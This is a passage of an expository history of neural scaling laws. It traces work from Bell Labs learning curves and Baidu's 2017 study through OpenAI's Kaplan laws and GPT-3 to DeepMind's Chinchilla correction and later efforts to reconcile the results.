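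Before OpenAI released the full GPT-2 model in November 2019, two master's students at Brown University with no experience of language modelling had rebuilt both the model and its dataset. Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues describe the work in *OpenGPT-2*. The students took an existing archive of Reddit posts, followed the links, extracted the English text and dropped near-duplicates and short pages. They published the result as OpenWebTextCorpus. Their model's perplexity was similar to GPT-2's on most datasets. They valued the computing, which Google supplied, at about $50,000, in line with what renting TPUs for a model of this size should have cost.

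Replicating GPT-2 was easier than creating it, because the students at Brown started from the code of Grover, another large language model, and everyone who followed OpenAI knew what size of model to build, what kind of text to train it on and, most usefully, that the effort would succeed. Still, these cases make it seem unlikely that GPT-2 depended on rare skills or secret data. The students could not, however, have provided the computing themselves.

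### Was text ever the bottleneck?

The first large language models were not limited by the amount of text available. Google had 130 billion words of news in early 2017, and GPT-2 had not learned all it could from 7 billion. C4 alone contains more than half as many words as GPT-3 was trained on. Google's multilingual successor to C4 contains 6.3 trillion tokens, according to Turski and colleagues, about 20 times GPT-3's total.

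Good text was harder to get than large amounts of text. OpenAI found raw Common Crawl text not good enough, and Google's news corpus, with its sentences shuffled, would not have taught a model to follow an argument over several paragraphs. Radford and colleagues noted that most earlier models had trained on one kind of writing, such as news, Wikipedia or fiction, and a model can only learn tasks that its text contains. Once someone had decided that a broad mixture was worth collecting, students could do the work, so the need for good text would have delayed another laboratory by months at most.

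The supply of text is a more serious limit now. In 2024 Meta trained Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens, 50 times GPT-3's total. That year Epoch AI estimated the usable stock of public human writing at roughly 300 trillion tokens and expected developers to use it up between 2026 and 2032. The estimate is rough, but the computation used to train leading models is growing much faster than the amount that people write. Developers have responded by training on text that models generate and on problems whose answers a program can check. Access to existing text has also tightened. Reddit began charging for large-scale use of its data in 2023, so a student would find it harder to build a new WebText today than the students in Munich and Providence did.

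## Baidu's measurements of scaling in 2017

By the end of 2017 a company could rent the processors and collect the text for a model of GPT-2's size, but it had no reliable way to predict how good the model would be. A learning curve, which plots a program's error against the number of training examples, can provide such a forecast. If the points form a regular pattern, a team can train on a small part of its data and extend the pattern to estimate how much the rest would reduce the error. In December 2017 researchers at Baidu, the Chinese search company, published learning curves for translation, language modelling, image recognition and speech recognition, and found the same mathematical form in all four.

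### Earlier learning curves

In the early 1990s, a group at AT&T Bell Laboratories in New Jersey did not have time to fully train every neural network it designed, because training one on all 60,000 of its handwritten digits could take three weeks. Training every candidate on a small sample and keeping the best would have been faster, but Cortes, Jackel and colleagues (1993) warned in *Learning Curves* that the ranking can change as the data grow, so the best network at 10,000 examples may not be the best at 60,000.

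They proposed measuring each candidate at several small sizes instead. A network makes more errors on new digits than on the ones it trained on. As the number of training examples, m, grows, the two error rates approach a common value, a, from opposite sides:

error on new examples = a + b ÷ mᵏ

error on training examples = a − b ÷ mᵏ

Adding the two gives 2a, which doesn't depend on m. Subtracting them gives 2b ÷ mᵏ, a power law. Both results are straight lines on logarithmic axes, so the group could read off a, b and k from a few measurements at small sizes and calculate the error at any larger size.

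Cortes and colleagues used the method to decide whether to spend three weeks training a version of LeNet, Yann LeCun's digit-recognition network, with additional filters. From three measurements on small samples, they predicted that after training on 60,000 digits its error would be less than half that of the original. They ran the full training, and the result agreed well with the prediction. They also noticed that k was smaller for harder tasks, so each extra example helped less.

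Banko and Brill (2001), in *Scaling to Very Very Large Corpora for Natural Language Disambiguation*, pointed out that researchers still compared language-processing methods on a million words or fewer, although hundreds of billions were available online. The two Microsoft researchers picked the task of choosing the right word from a set that people often confuse, such as "to", "too" and "two". This task needs no paid labels because any well-edited text already contains the right answers.

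The accuracy of the best published method seemed to be levelling off as its training text grew to a million words. In a companion paper, *Mitigating the Paucity-of-Data Problem*, Banko and Brill trained five methods on much more text, four of them on up to a billion words. Accuracy kept rising by roughly the same amount with each tenfold increase in text. The worst method, when trained on about 20 million words, beat the best method trained on one million. A very simple method that counted neighbouring words was among the best at a million words and the worst at a billion. Even at a billion words, 57% of one method's errors involved informative words that were missing from its training text, so more text could have fixed them.

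Most language tasks needed labels, however. Banko and Brill estimated that checking the part of speech of every word in a billion-word collection would take 1.5 million hours and cost $15 million. They hoped better tools could greatly reduce the cost, but nobody had those tools yet.

### Twelve thousand hours of speech

Andrew Ng, who had worked on the billion-parameter networks at both Google and Stanford, moved to Baidu. Adam Coates, who had built the Stanford cluster with him, became director of Baidu's Silicon Valley AI Lab. The lab aimed to develop technologies that would affect at least 100 million people, according to a podcast from the start-up investor Y Combinator (2017). Speech recognition was one of its main projects.

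*Deep Speech 2* (2015) describes a recurrent network that turns recorded speech into text. Baidu trained it on 11,940 hours of English, most of it from its own recordings, using machines with eight GPUs each. To find out how much the data mattered, the team also trained a version with 68 million parameters on random samples of the recordings. The table gives the percentage of words that each version got wrong.

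| Hours of speech | Ordinary recordings | Noisy recordings |
|---|---|---|
| 120 | 29.2% | 51.0% |
| 1,200 | 13.8% | 23.0% |
| 2,400 | 11.7% | 20.4% |
| 6,000 | 9.5% | 15.9% |
| 12,000 | 8.5% | 13.6% |

The team called this a power law in which every tenfold increase in data cuts the error by about 40%. That fits the step from 1,200 to 12,000 hours, but the step from 120 to 1,200 hours cut the error by more than half. A true power law would give equal percentage cuts, so the curve was flattening slightly, probably because a network of fixed size can learn only so much. In a separate test, increasing the network from 18 million to 100 million parameters lowered the error on ordinary recordings from 10.6% to 7.8%.

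Dario Amodei, who worked on the system and now runs the AI company Anthropic, recalled in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Dario Amodei* that he joined Baidu in late 2014, worked first on speech recognition, and noticed "very early on" what researchers now call scaling laws. He said others kept insisting that the field lacked the right algorithms. He was speaking ten years later, and his company's business depends on scaling, but the speech table from 2015 supports his account. So does a post for NVIDIA's developer site in which Baidu's speech team attributed deep learning's success to the fact that it "scales well" with data.

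In an interview with the investment firm a16z, Amodei said that GPT-2, in 2019, had made him confident that scaling would continue.

### Google's 300 million photographs

Sun, Shrivastava and colleagues observed in *Revisiting Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data in Deep Learning Era* (2017) that GPUs and networks had grown every year since AlexNet, while the largest commonly used set of labelled photographs had stayed at about a million. Google had a set of 300 million images, called JFT-300M. Software had assigned its labels from signals such as web page text and user behaviour, and about 20% of the labels were wrong. Training a 101-layer network on JFT-300M took 50 GPUs two months and completed four passes through the images instead of the planned ten.

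The network then trained further on ImageNet and classified 79.2% of its photographs correctly, compared with 77.5% for the same design trained on ImageNet alone. Larger networks gained more from the extra data, which added 3 percentage points to the score of a 152-layer network on a standard test of finding objects in pictures and 1.87 to that of a 50-layer one. The group concluded that performance rises with the logarithm of the number of images, meaning that every tenfold increase adds the same number of points.

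A logarithmic rise can't continue forever, because the score would eventually pass 100%, whereas the error in a power law keeps falling without reaching zero. Over a limited range the two are hard to tell apart. If each tenfold increase in data cuts the error by 14%, an error of 1.00 falls to 0.86, then 0.74, then 0.64. A logarithmic curve would fall by the same amount each time, and these drops of 0.14, 0.12 and 0.10 are similar enough that a few noisy measurements could fit either formula. Sun and colleagues also tested their network mostly on tasks other than the one it had learned from, so their scores didn't have to follow the same curve as its error on the original task.

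### How the Baidu group measured its curves

By 2017, several groups had seen error fall steadily with more data, but each had studied only one kind of task, and their methods differed. In *Deep Learning Scaling Is Predictable, Empirically* (2017), Hestness, Narang and seven colleagues at Baidu applied the same procedure to four kinds of task.

1. They chose a network design that had recently set records, reproduced the published result, and then removed techniques that deliberately limit what a network can memorise.
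2. They shuffled the training data and took a series of subsets, each about twice as large as the one before (0.1% of the data, 0.2%, 0.4% and so on). They kept one separate set of examples to test every network.
3. On the smallest subset, they trained many versions of the network with different numbers and sizes of layers, and kept the version with the lowest error on the test examples.
4. For each larger subset, they estimated from the previous one how much bigger the network should be, trained a range of sizes around that estimate, and again kept the best. They often varied other settings too, such as the batch size.
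5. They plotted the best error at each size on logarithmic axes.

Hestness and colleagues searched for a new network at every dataset size, which is the main difference between their measurements and the Deep Speech 2 table. When they kept a speech network at 1.7 million parameters, it stopped improving after about 170 hours of recordings. A network of 6 million parameters stopped at about 860 hours. A curve for one network therefore mixes the effect of data with the limits of that network. Plotting the best network at each dataset size shows what a team would get if it enlarged the data and the network together.

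This searching took roughly 50 years of GPU time. At Amazon's 2016 price of 90 cents an hour for one GPU, renting that much time would have cost about $400,000, more than twice the estimated cost of training GPT-2 once on rented V100s.

### The three parts of a learning curve

The Baidu group summarised its results with one formula:

error = α × m^β

Here m is the number of training examples. The constant α sets the height of the curve, and the exponent β, which is negative, sets how steeply the error falls.

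The formula describes only the middle part of the curve. With very little data, a network does no better than guessing. On ImageNet, its loss stayed near 6.9 until it had about 25 photographs of each category. Assigning equal probability to all 1,000 categories gives the same loss. The power-law region began after that point.

More training data can reduce error only down to a floor. Nobody can predict a fair coin correctly more than half the time, however many tosses they have studied, and wrong labels in the test data add errors that no network can avoid. Hestness and colleagues reached this floor in toy problems but not in any of the four real tasks.

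Theory had led the group to expect steeper curves, since most earlier work predicted an exponent of −0.5 or −1. The group's proof for a simple case shows where −0.5 comes from. Suppose a program estimates how often a fair coin lands heads by counting past tosses. After 100 tosses its estimate is off by about 0.04 on average, and after 400 tosses by about 0.02. Four times the data halves the error because random variations partly cancel out. On real tasks, the group measured exponents between −0.07 and −0.35, and nobody could explain the values.

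### The exponents

The last two columns of the table follow from the formula. Using ten times the data multiplies the error by 10^β, and halving the error takes 2^(−1/β) times the data. For images, halving the error takes 2^(1/0.309), or about 9, times the data.

| Task | Measure of error | Exponent | Error cut from 10 times the data | Data needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image recognition | Wrong first guesses | −0.309 | 51% | 9 times |
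| Speech recognition | Wrong characters | −0.299 | 50% | 10 times |
| German-to-English translation | Wrong tokens | −0.128 | 26% | 225 times |
| Language model, by character | Loss | −0.094 | 19% | 1,600 times |
| Language model, by word | Loss | −0.066 | 14% | 36,000 times |

Better designs lowered the curve without making it steeper. For predicting words, the group compared LSTMs of two and four layers with recurrent highway networks, a different kind of recurrent network. All had almost the same exponent, although the four-layer LSTM was about 1.5% worse throughout. In the character models, switching to the Adam training method lowered the loss by about 5% at every dataset size without changing the slope. In speech, two designs with very different ways of producing text had exponents of −0.299 and −0.296.

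The exponents depend on the choice of error measure as well as the task, so they shouldn't be read as a ranking of how well deep learning suits each task. On the same photographs, the exponent was −0.488 for the top-5 error and −0.309 for the error of the first guess. Four times as many photographs would have roughly halved the top-5 error.

The best network size also grew with the data, but more slowly. For word models, the best number of parameters grew as the amount of text to the power of 0.69, so with ten times the text, the best model had about five times the parameters. For images, the exponent was 0.57.

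### Why the language result could put people off

The Baidu study was encouraging for speech recognition, because ten times as many recordings would halve the errors. The results for language were much less encouraging, and Hestness and colleagues wrote that its small exponents meant models would need "significantly more data to significantly improve accuracy".

Halving a word model's loss would take more computation than a reader might guess from the table. Besides 36,000 times as much text, it would call for a network about 1,400 times as large. Training computation grows with the number of parameters multiplied by the number of words, so it would have to increase something like 50 million times. The Baidu group did not publish this figure, but readers could have calculated it from the group's results. Even 300,000 times the computation, the growth from AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero, would have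 cut a word model's loss by only about 39%.

A reader could also have concluded that the money should go to new ideas. If a new design cut error by 10% at every dataset size, an image-recognition model with the old design could match it by training on 1.4 times as much data, while a word-level language model would need about five times as much. A better design therefore saves more data when the curve is flatter. Hestness and colleagues wrote that the possible gains in language would be "immense" if someone could find a way to make the curve steeper.

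The optimistic reading is that a small fall in loss can be a large improvement in prediction, because loss is a logarithm. For example, a word model with a loss of 4.0 has a perplexity of 55. With ten times the text, the formula gives a loss of 3.44 and a perplexity of 31. With a thousand times the text, the perplexity is about 13. Halving the loss was not a sensible target and may not be possible, because nobody can predict ordinary writing perfectly.

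The text for these steps was also cheap. Training on ten times as much speech requires ten times as many transcripts, whereas Google already had a news collection more than 100 times the size of the One Billion Word Benchmark. The curve for language was also the most regular of the four, so a company that increased its data tenfold could be fairly sure how its model's loss would change.

Baidu's measurements didn't show whether a lower loss would be useful. In 2017, language models were mostly used to help other programs choose between similar candidates. In *Deep Speech 2*, adding a language model to the best English network in one comparison cut the word error rate from 14.9% to 9.5%. That large gain came from a simple table of word counts, and a slightly better table would have added less. GPT-2 later provided evidence that a model trained only to predict text could also answer questions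 or translate, however badly.

### How far the evidence went

The curves are straight partly because of how the group tuned its models. As the subsets grew, the language models began to fall behind the trend, at about 10% of the data for word-level models and 2% for character-level ones. The group took this as a sign of bad settings and searched for better ones, mostly by raising batch sizes and learning rates (how far each update moves the parameters), which closed much of the gap. The group may well have been right, since larger networks are harder to train. But searching further when a point is off the line, and stopping when it is on the line, tends to produce straight lines. The results are therefore better evidence of what a well-tuned network can reach than of what happens when someone simply adds data.

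The language curves covered little text by later standards. The word models used at most 40% of the One Billion Word Benchmark, about 330 million words, with a vocabulary of only 10,000 words. The character models used at most 4% of it. The group often ran out of GPU memory on the largest subsets, and its longest runs took six weeks. GPT-2 was trained on a collection about 20 times as large as the biggest word subset, and GPT-3 on about 600 times as many words.

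Google's results from January 2017 suggest that the curve could be flatter with more training data. The loss of its best mixture-of-experts model fell by only about 8% between 10 billion and 100 billion words, where Baidu's exponent predicts 14%. The comparison is rough because Google's models did very little arithmetic per word for their size, and the figure for 10 billion words comes from partway through a single run.

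Baidu's language models were all recurrent networks, so their results could not show how the transformer, introduced only six months before the paper, would behave. The study related both error and network size to the amount of data, but it left readers to combine the two relationships and gave no law for computation. OpenAI's 2020 paper on scaling laws measured the effect of computation directly, on transformers. Researchers still disagree about how much credit Baidu and OpenAI each deserve.

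Finally, every subset was a random sample of the same collection, so the curves show only the effect of adding more data of the same kind. A team that wants ten times as much text usually has to take some of it from other sources. This problem still affects scaling forecasts. *Decoding the decoder* (2026) fits a power law to a system that reads speech from electrodes in the brain, and projects that increasing the data from about 10,000 sentences to 100,000 would lower the word error rate from 25.6% to 8.4%. The paper warns that such forecasts assume stable data, whereas implanted electrodes drift over time.

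### Advice for chip designers and research managers

Hestness and colleagues drew practical conclusions for hardware designers and research planners. For hardware, they wrote that each faster generation of chips could bring "a predictable step function improvement" in accuracy. A chip designer could therefore estimate how much a proposed feature would improve accuracy.

They applied this to techniques that trade accuracy for speed, such as storing numbers with fewer bits. Some of these reduce accuracy by up to 20%, but the group thought the loss "might be easily recoverable", because a faster chip can train a larger model on more data. Their exponents support this for images, where a network needs about 1.8 times as much data to make up for a 20% higher error, but a word model would need about 16 times as much.

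The group wrote that progress in network design depended on "unreliable epiphany", and that larger datasets and more computation were the lower-risk route. A team could use the curves to estimate how much computing power it needed to reach a given accuracy, and then decide whether to buy it. OpenAI later used a similar approach on a larger scale. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes fitting a power law to models that used 1,000 to 10,000 times less computation than GPT-4 and, shortly after training began, using it to predict GPT-4's final loss accurately. The law has an extra constant for the loss that more computation cannot remove. *OWLS* (2025) uses a power law to predict how many words a speech recogniser gets wrong as its size and training computation grow.

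The group's other suggestion was more doubtful. If all designs have the same slope, the best design on a small dataset will also be the best on a large one, so researchers can compare designs on small datasets and scale up only the best. The Bell Laboratories group had warned against this shortcut, and Banko and Brill had found at Microsoft that one of the best methods at a million words became the worst at a billion. Baidu's comparison was fairer in one respect, because its researchers retuned each network at every size, while Banko and Brill used default settings. But for language the Baidu group had compared only recurrent networks, and a different kind of network might have had a steeper curve.

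### What Baidu did with the result

Baidu had most of what it needed to act on its scaling study, which was the best evidence then available about the effect of training on more text. It had GPUs and people who could program them, and the *Deep Speech 2* team had already used 8 billion lines of Mandarin text to build the word-count model for its Chinese speech recogniser.

Baidu's lab used the finding to improve its existing products. According to the announcement of a talk by Joel Hestness at a conference run by the technology publisher O'Reilly, the lab wanted larger datasets and more computation to make its new systems for recognising and generating speech and for processing language more accurate. Given the slopes, this was a reasonable choice. Ten times the data would halve the errors of a speech recogniser that customers already used, while it would cut a language model's loss by only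 14%, an improvement with no obvious customer. Baidu did not publish a language model of GPT-2's size before OpenAI did.

Several people who had worked on these projects soon appeared on papers from other laboratories. The table lists their names as printed on the papers.

| Researcher | Work at Baidu | Later paper |
|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei | Deep Speech 2 | OpenAI's scaling laws (2020), GPT-3 (2020) |
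| Rewon Child | A 2017 study of speech recognition | OpenAI's scaling laws (2020), GPT-3 (2020) |
| Heewoo Jun | The 2017 scaling study | OpenAI's second scaling paper (2020), on images, video and other data |
| Sharan Narang, Yanqi Zhou | The 2017 scaling study | Google's T5 (2019) |
| Mostofa Ali Patwary | The 2017 scaling study | NVIDIA's Megatron-LM (2019), a system for training large transformers |
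| Jared Casper, Bryan Catanzaro | Deep Speech and Deep Speech 2 | NVIDIA's Megatron-LM (2019) |

Within three years, four of the nine people who wrote the scaling study were working on large models at OpenAI, Google or NVIDIA. Amodei told a16z that he spent a year at Google Brain, one of Google's AI laboratories, before becoming one of the first people to join OpenAI. Catanzaro returned to NVIDIA, where he had been working when he helped build Stanford's cluster in 2013.

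By 2019 Google, NVIDIA and OpenAI each employed someone who had helped to measure how error falls with data, and OpenAI had cited the study in its GPT-2 paper. It is therefore hard to argue that these laboratories knew nothing of Baidu's curves. Author lists don't record who persuaded whom, however. Google had its own reasons to build T5, and NVIDIA had an obvious interest in software that needed many GPUs.

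## OpenAI's scaling laws and GPT-3

A laboratory with a fixed amount of GPU time could not work out from Baidu's curves alone how large a model to train, how much text to use or what loss to expect. In January 2020 Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI answered all three questions, and within months OpenAI acted on the answers by training GPT-3. Two years later DeepMind showed that the advice about model size was wrong.

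### The experiments

Kaplan and colleagues trained transformers ranging from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion. Their text was WebText, enlarged with pages that Reddit users had linked to in the first ten months of 2018. Most runs lasted 250,000 updates with batches of 524,288 tokens, about 131 billion tokens in total, or nearly six passes through the text. Training the largest models took roughly as much computation as training GPT-2. In other runs the group cut the text to as little as 22 million tokens, or changed the batch size, the length of the passages and the shape of the network.

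For a given total size, a model's depth and width had very little effect on its loss. A very wide model with only six layers came within 3% of the loss of a 48-layer model shaped like GPT-2. A team planning a large model could therefore focus on its total size and choose the depth and width to suit its hardware.

The group also trained LSTMs on the same text. The LSTMs predicted the first tokens of a passage as well as transformers did, but predicted later tokens less well, where a model has more preceding text to use.

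When counting parameters, the group excluded the embedding, a table that turns each token in the vocabulary into a list of numbers, and this caused trouble later. Models of different depths fell on a single curve when the embedding was excluded but spread out when it was counted.

### Three power laws

Each law describes how the loss falls when one quantity is scarce and the others are plentiful:

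loss = (constant ÷ quantity)^exponent

The constants depend on how the software splits text into tokens, so they have no wider meaning, but other laboratories could use the exponents. The table also shows what each exponent implies.

| Quantity | Exponent | Range tested | Loss cut from 10 times as much | Increase needed to halve the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 0.076 | about a millionfold | 16% | 9,100 times |
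| Training tokens | 0.095 | about a thousandfold | 20% | 1,500 times |
| Computation | 0.050 | about a hundred-millionfold | 11% | 1 million times |

The law for computation assumes that a team picks the best model size for its budget. Its constant is 3.1 × 10⁸ petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is 10¹⁵ FLOP per second for a day, or 8.64 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. The formula gives a loss of 1.98 (a perplexity of 7.2) for 364 petaflop/s-days and a loss of 1.76 (a perplexity of 5.8) for 3,640. Whether that improvement is worth ten times the money depends on what the better model can do, which the formula doesn't predict.

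Kaplan and colleagues had some evidence that the pattern was general. They tested their models on books, Wikipedia and Common Crawl, none of which they had trained on, and the loss fell with nearly the same exponent. A power law also fitted the results clearly better than a logarithm. But they had no theory to explain the laws, and they wrote that this made it difficult to know when to trust the laws.

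### How to spend a larger budget

Computation is roughly six times the parameters times the tokens, so a fixed budget forces a choice between a larger model and more training. Kaplan and colleagues made the choice with a second formula for the loss partway through training:

loss = (constant ÷ parameters)^0.077 + (constant ÷ updates)^0.76

The first term is the loss the model would reach if training went on forever. The second is the extra loss from stopping early. Adding 1% more parameters lowers the first term by about 0.08%, while 1% more updates lowers the second by about 0.8%. These two changes reduce the total loss equally when the second term is a tenth of the first. A team should therefore stop training when the loss is still 10% above its final level, and use the compute it saves to train a larger model.

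Researchers usually trained for much longer, until the loss was perhaps 2% above its final level. The group calculated that, compared with this practice, its recipe reaches the same loss with a model 2.7 times as large, about an eighth as many updates and 65% less computation.

The best number of parameters grows as training computation to the power of 0.73, and the best amount of text as computation to the power of 0.27. With ten times the computation, the model should therefore be 5.4 times as large and trained on 1.9 times as much text. The group concluded that "big models may be more important than big data".

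The formulas contradicted each other at very large scales. If training text grows as slowly as they recommend, the lowest loss that the law for data allows eventually exceeds the loss that the law for computation predicts. Kaplan and colleagues estimated that this would happen at around 10,000 petaflop/s-days and a trillion parameters, give or take a factor of ten, and thought that point was many orders of magnitude away. That same year, GPT-3 used more than a third of that computation.

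### Comparing the Baidu and OpenAI studies

| | Baidu, 2017 | OpenAI, 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Networks for language | Recurrent | Transformers, plus LSTMs for comparison |
| Tasks | Language, translation, images, speech | Language |
| What the group varied | Amount of data, with a new search for the best network each time | Parameters, data, computation, batch size, shape |
| Most text used | About 330 million words | About 16 billion words |
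| Loss cut from 10 times the data | 14% (words), 19% (characters) | 20% (tokens) |
| Loss cut from 10 times the computation | No estimate | 11% |
| Data needed for 10 times the parameters | 28 times | 5.5 times, to avoid overfitting |
| Advice for a fixed budget | None | 5.4 times the parameters and 1.9 times the text for 10 times the computation |

In both studies, loss falls smoothly and slowly as data grow. The exact percentages aren't comparable, because whole words, characters and tokens are different things to predict.

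The last row matters most to a laboratory. A manager at Baidu could predict how much a larger dataset would help, while a manager at OpenAI could start from the number of GPUs available and work out the model size, the amount of text and the expected loss.

Near the end of their paper, Kaplan and colleagues called the Baidu paper and a 2019 follow-up by some of the same people "perhaps the closest to ours in the literature". They noted that Baidu had found that data must grow faster than the model, while OpenAI found that it could grow more slowly. DeepMind later concluded that the two should grow at the same rate. Kaplan and colleagues also credited Banko and Brill with early evidence of power laws, and noted in a footnote that Rosenfeld and colleagues had made similar predictions in a 2019 paper that appeared after OpenAI's work was complete.

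### Who discovered scaling laws?

People argued over credit again in late 2024. Sensi Tech Hub's *Did China's Baidu discover scaling laws before OpenAI?*, a repost of a South China Morning Post article, describes online discussions about whether Baidu had worked out the main idea first. It also quotes Amodei recalling that he saw the pattern in Baidu's speech models. The quote closely matches what he said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that November.

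The dates support those who credit Baidu with finding scaling laws first. Baidu's researchers published their paper two years before OpenAI's, reported power laws in four fields and wrote that a model's error could be forecast. At least two of the ten people who wrote OpenAI's paper, Amodei and Rewon Child, had worked at Baidu.

The case for crediting OpenAI with scaling laws rests on what it added to Baidu's work. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, the DeepMind paper that corrected OpenAI's advice, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) credit Kaplan and colleagues with first showing a predictable relationship between model size and loss "over many orders of magnitude". OpenAI's laws also led directly to a very large model, while Baidu's did not. In an essay on export controls, Amodei claims only that he and his Anthropic co-founders were "among the first to document"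 scaling laws when they worked at OpenAI.

Much of the dispute comes from using "scaling law" for several findings. If the term means that error falls as a power of the amount of data, Baidu came before OpenAI but long after Bell Laboratories, which used such curves to plan training runs in 1993. If it means a law relating a language model's loss to its size and the computation used to train it, OpenAI has the better claim, although Rosenfeld and colleagues were close. Baidu deserves more credit than it usually gets for showing that language models followed a power law.

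### The decision to train GPT-3

According to the list of contributions in the GPT-3 paper, Jared Kaplan and Sam McCandlish, who had led the work on scaling laws, "initially predicted that a giant language model should show continued gains" and then used the laws to help decide how large the model and its dataset should be. Ilya Sutskever was an early advocate of scaling up this kind of model, and Amodei designed and led the research. Brown and colleagues also thanked David Luan for supporting the project at the start. Amodei has since said that results from the first GPT, which he dated to 2017, convinced him that language was the field in which to scale, because there were trillions of words to train on.

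The list covers only contributions, so it doesn't show who at OpenAI doubted the plan. Researchers elsewhere did have doubts. Brown and colleagues quote one group that discussed results on LAMBADA, a test of predicting a passage's last word. Doubling the size of the best model, from 8 billion parameters to 17 billion, had improved the score by only 1.5%, and the group concluded that adding hardware and data by orders of magnitude was "not the path forward".

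The scaling laws let OpenAI forecast GPT-3's loss, but not what a model with that loss could do. Even the loss forecast was a long extrapolation, since GPT-3 would use more than 250 times as much computation as the largest models behind the laws. For evidence about abilities, OpenAI relied on GPT-2, which had shown weak abilities without any training on particular tasks. Brown and colleagues thought it "plausible" that these abilities would also grow with scale.

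### What GPT-3 cost

Training the largest GPT-3 model took 3,640 petaflop/s-days, or 3.14 × 10²³ FLOP, about 300 times the middle estimate for GPT-2. OpenAI also trained seven smaller models, from 125 million to 13 billion parameters, on the same 300 billion tokens to check that the trend held. Together they took about 515 petaflop/s-days, 14% as much as the largest, so a team that trains the small models first can test a forecast with relatively little compute.

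Based on the speed OpenAI measured, GPT-3's main training run used about 3.5 million V100 GPU-hours. At Amazon's 2017 list price of $3.06 an hour, that would have cost about $11 million. OpenAI would have paid its partner Microsoft much less per hour, but the estimate leaves out salaries, failed runs and earlier experiments.

Brown and colleagues took most of GPT-3's training text from Common Crawl, which OpenAI had rejected for GPT-2. They trained a program to keep mostly pages that resembled WebText, Wikipedia or books, which reduced 45 terabytes of compressed text to 410 billion tokens. They then added the enlarged WebText, two collections of books and Wikipedia, and sampled some of these more often than in proportion to their size. Training went through Wikipedia more than three times but covered less than half of the filtered Common Crawl.

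OpenAI tried to remove test questions from GPT-3's training text, but a bug in the filter let some through. Retraining the model would have been too expensive even for OpenAI, so the group measured the overlap and left out several tests that had almost certainly appeared in full in the training text.

### What the results showed

The riskiest extrapolation worked, because the loss followed the predicted curve for another two orders of magnitude of training compute with "only a slight (if any) departure".

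The new finding was that larger models could learn a task from examples in their input. In few-shot learning, the user writes ten to a hundred solved examples followed by a new question, and the model continues the text without any change to its parameters. The table compares this with giving the model no examples and with the best earlier result. On the two question-answering tests, the earlier result came from a system that researchers had trained on the task and that could look up documents.

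| Test | GPT-3, no examples | GPT-3, with examples | Best earlier result |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAMBADA (last word of a passage) | 76.2% | 86.4% | 68.0% |
| TriviaQA (factual questions) | 64.3% | 71.2% | 68.0% |
| Natural Questions (factual questions) | 14.6% | 29.9% | 44.5% |
| HellaSwag (choosing an ending) | 78.9% | 79.3% | 85.6% |
| StoryCloze (choosing an ending) | 83.2% | 87.7% | 91.8% |

GPT-2 had answered 4.1% of Natural Questions correctly without examples. Few people could have predicted these results from the loss, as the LAMBADA benchmark shows. On LAMBADA, adding solved examples to the prompt lowered the accuracy of the smallest GPT-3 model by almost 20% and raised that of the largest by 10%, so a team that had tested the method only on small models would have abandoned it.

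GPT-3 was still bad at some tasks. On a test of whether a statement follows from a passage, it scored between 34% and 40% in three rounds, where guessing would score about 33%. It scored 51% at judging whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, which is no better than chance. It could hardly ever work out a word that was spelled backwards.

*Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021) describes a workshop about GPT-3, where participants found it remarkable that its abilities came merely from a larger model and more text. Several expected the trend to continue well beyond GPT-3. One compared the project to a particle accelerator because it needed so many people with different skills.

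### DeepMind's correction

In 2021 DeepMind published a paper on Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters trained on 300 billion tokens, as many as GPT-3 was trained on. Hoffmann and colleagues then asked whether splitting the same computation differently between model size and training data would have produced a better model. They trained more than 400 models, with 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens.

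The clearest of DeepMind's three methods fixed the amount of computation and trained models of several sizes with it, so that smaller models got more text. Very small models could not learn enough and very large ones saw too little text, so the best size lay in between. Across nine amounts of computation, up to 3 × 10²¹ FLOP, the best size grew in proportion to computation raised to the power of 0.49. The other two methods gave exponents of 0.50 and 0.46, compared with OpenAI's 0.73. By these figures, a developer with ten times the computation should use about 3.2 times the parameters and 3.2 times the text.

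To test this, the group trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens of text. It had a quarter of Gopher's parameters and more than four times its training text, so training the two models took about the same amount of computation. Chinchilla beat Gopher, GPT-3 and a 530-billion-parameter model from Microsoft and NVIDIA on a wide range of tests. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in dozens of subjects, it scored 67.5%, more than 7 percentage points above Gopher. It also needed much less computation to run.

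People usually shorten the result to a rule of 20 training tokens per parameter, whereas GPT-3 had 1.7. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that the rule only minimises loss for a given training budget. A company that expects heavy use may do better with a smaller model trained for far longer, because each answer costs less.

### Why the 2020 exponent was too high

Hoffmann and colleagues attributed the difference between their results and OpenAI's to the learning rate. Training works best if the rate falls towards zero as the run ends. OpenAI had planned every run for 131 billion tokens and measured the loss along the way, so after 5 billion tokens the rate had not yet been lowered, and the loss was higher than it would have been in a run planned for that length.

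Later experiments gave evidence against this. In *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024), Porian, Wortsman and colleagues reproduced OpenAI's procedure and then changed it step by step, using more than 900 training runs on two collections of web text. For each change, the table gives the resulting exponent that links the best model size to computation.

| Procedure | OpenWebText2 | RefinedWeb |
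|---|---|---|
| Copy of OpenAI's | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| Also counting the last layer's arithmetic | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| Also shortening the warm-up | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Also lowering the learning rate by the end of each run | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Tuning batch size and learning rate instead | 0.52 | 0.50 |

(The copy starts at about 0.85 because OpenAI's raw measurement was 0.88. Kaplan and colleagues reduced it to 0.73 by correcting for their oversized batches.)

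The last layer of a language model scores every token in the vocabulary. OpenAI left this layer and the embedding out of its count of computation. Among the models that Porian and colleagues trained, the omitted computation was about 10% of the total for the larger ones but about 90% for the smallest, which therefore appeared to need far less computation than they did.

OpenAI began training every model with a warm-up of 1.57 billion tokens, during which the learning rate rose gradually. Small models needed extra text just to get through the warm-up, so small computing budgets seemed to call for a lot of text, and the amount appeared to rise slowly as budgets grew. Nearly all the extra computation therefore seemed to go into making the model larger. The batch size of 524,288 tokens had a similar effect, because a small budget ran out after a few hundred updates.

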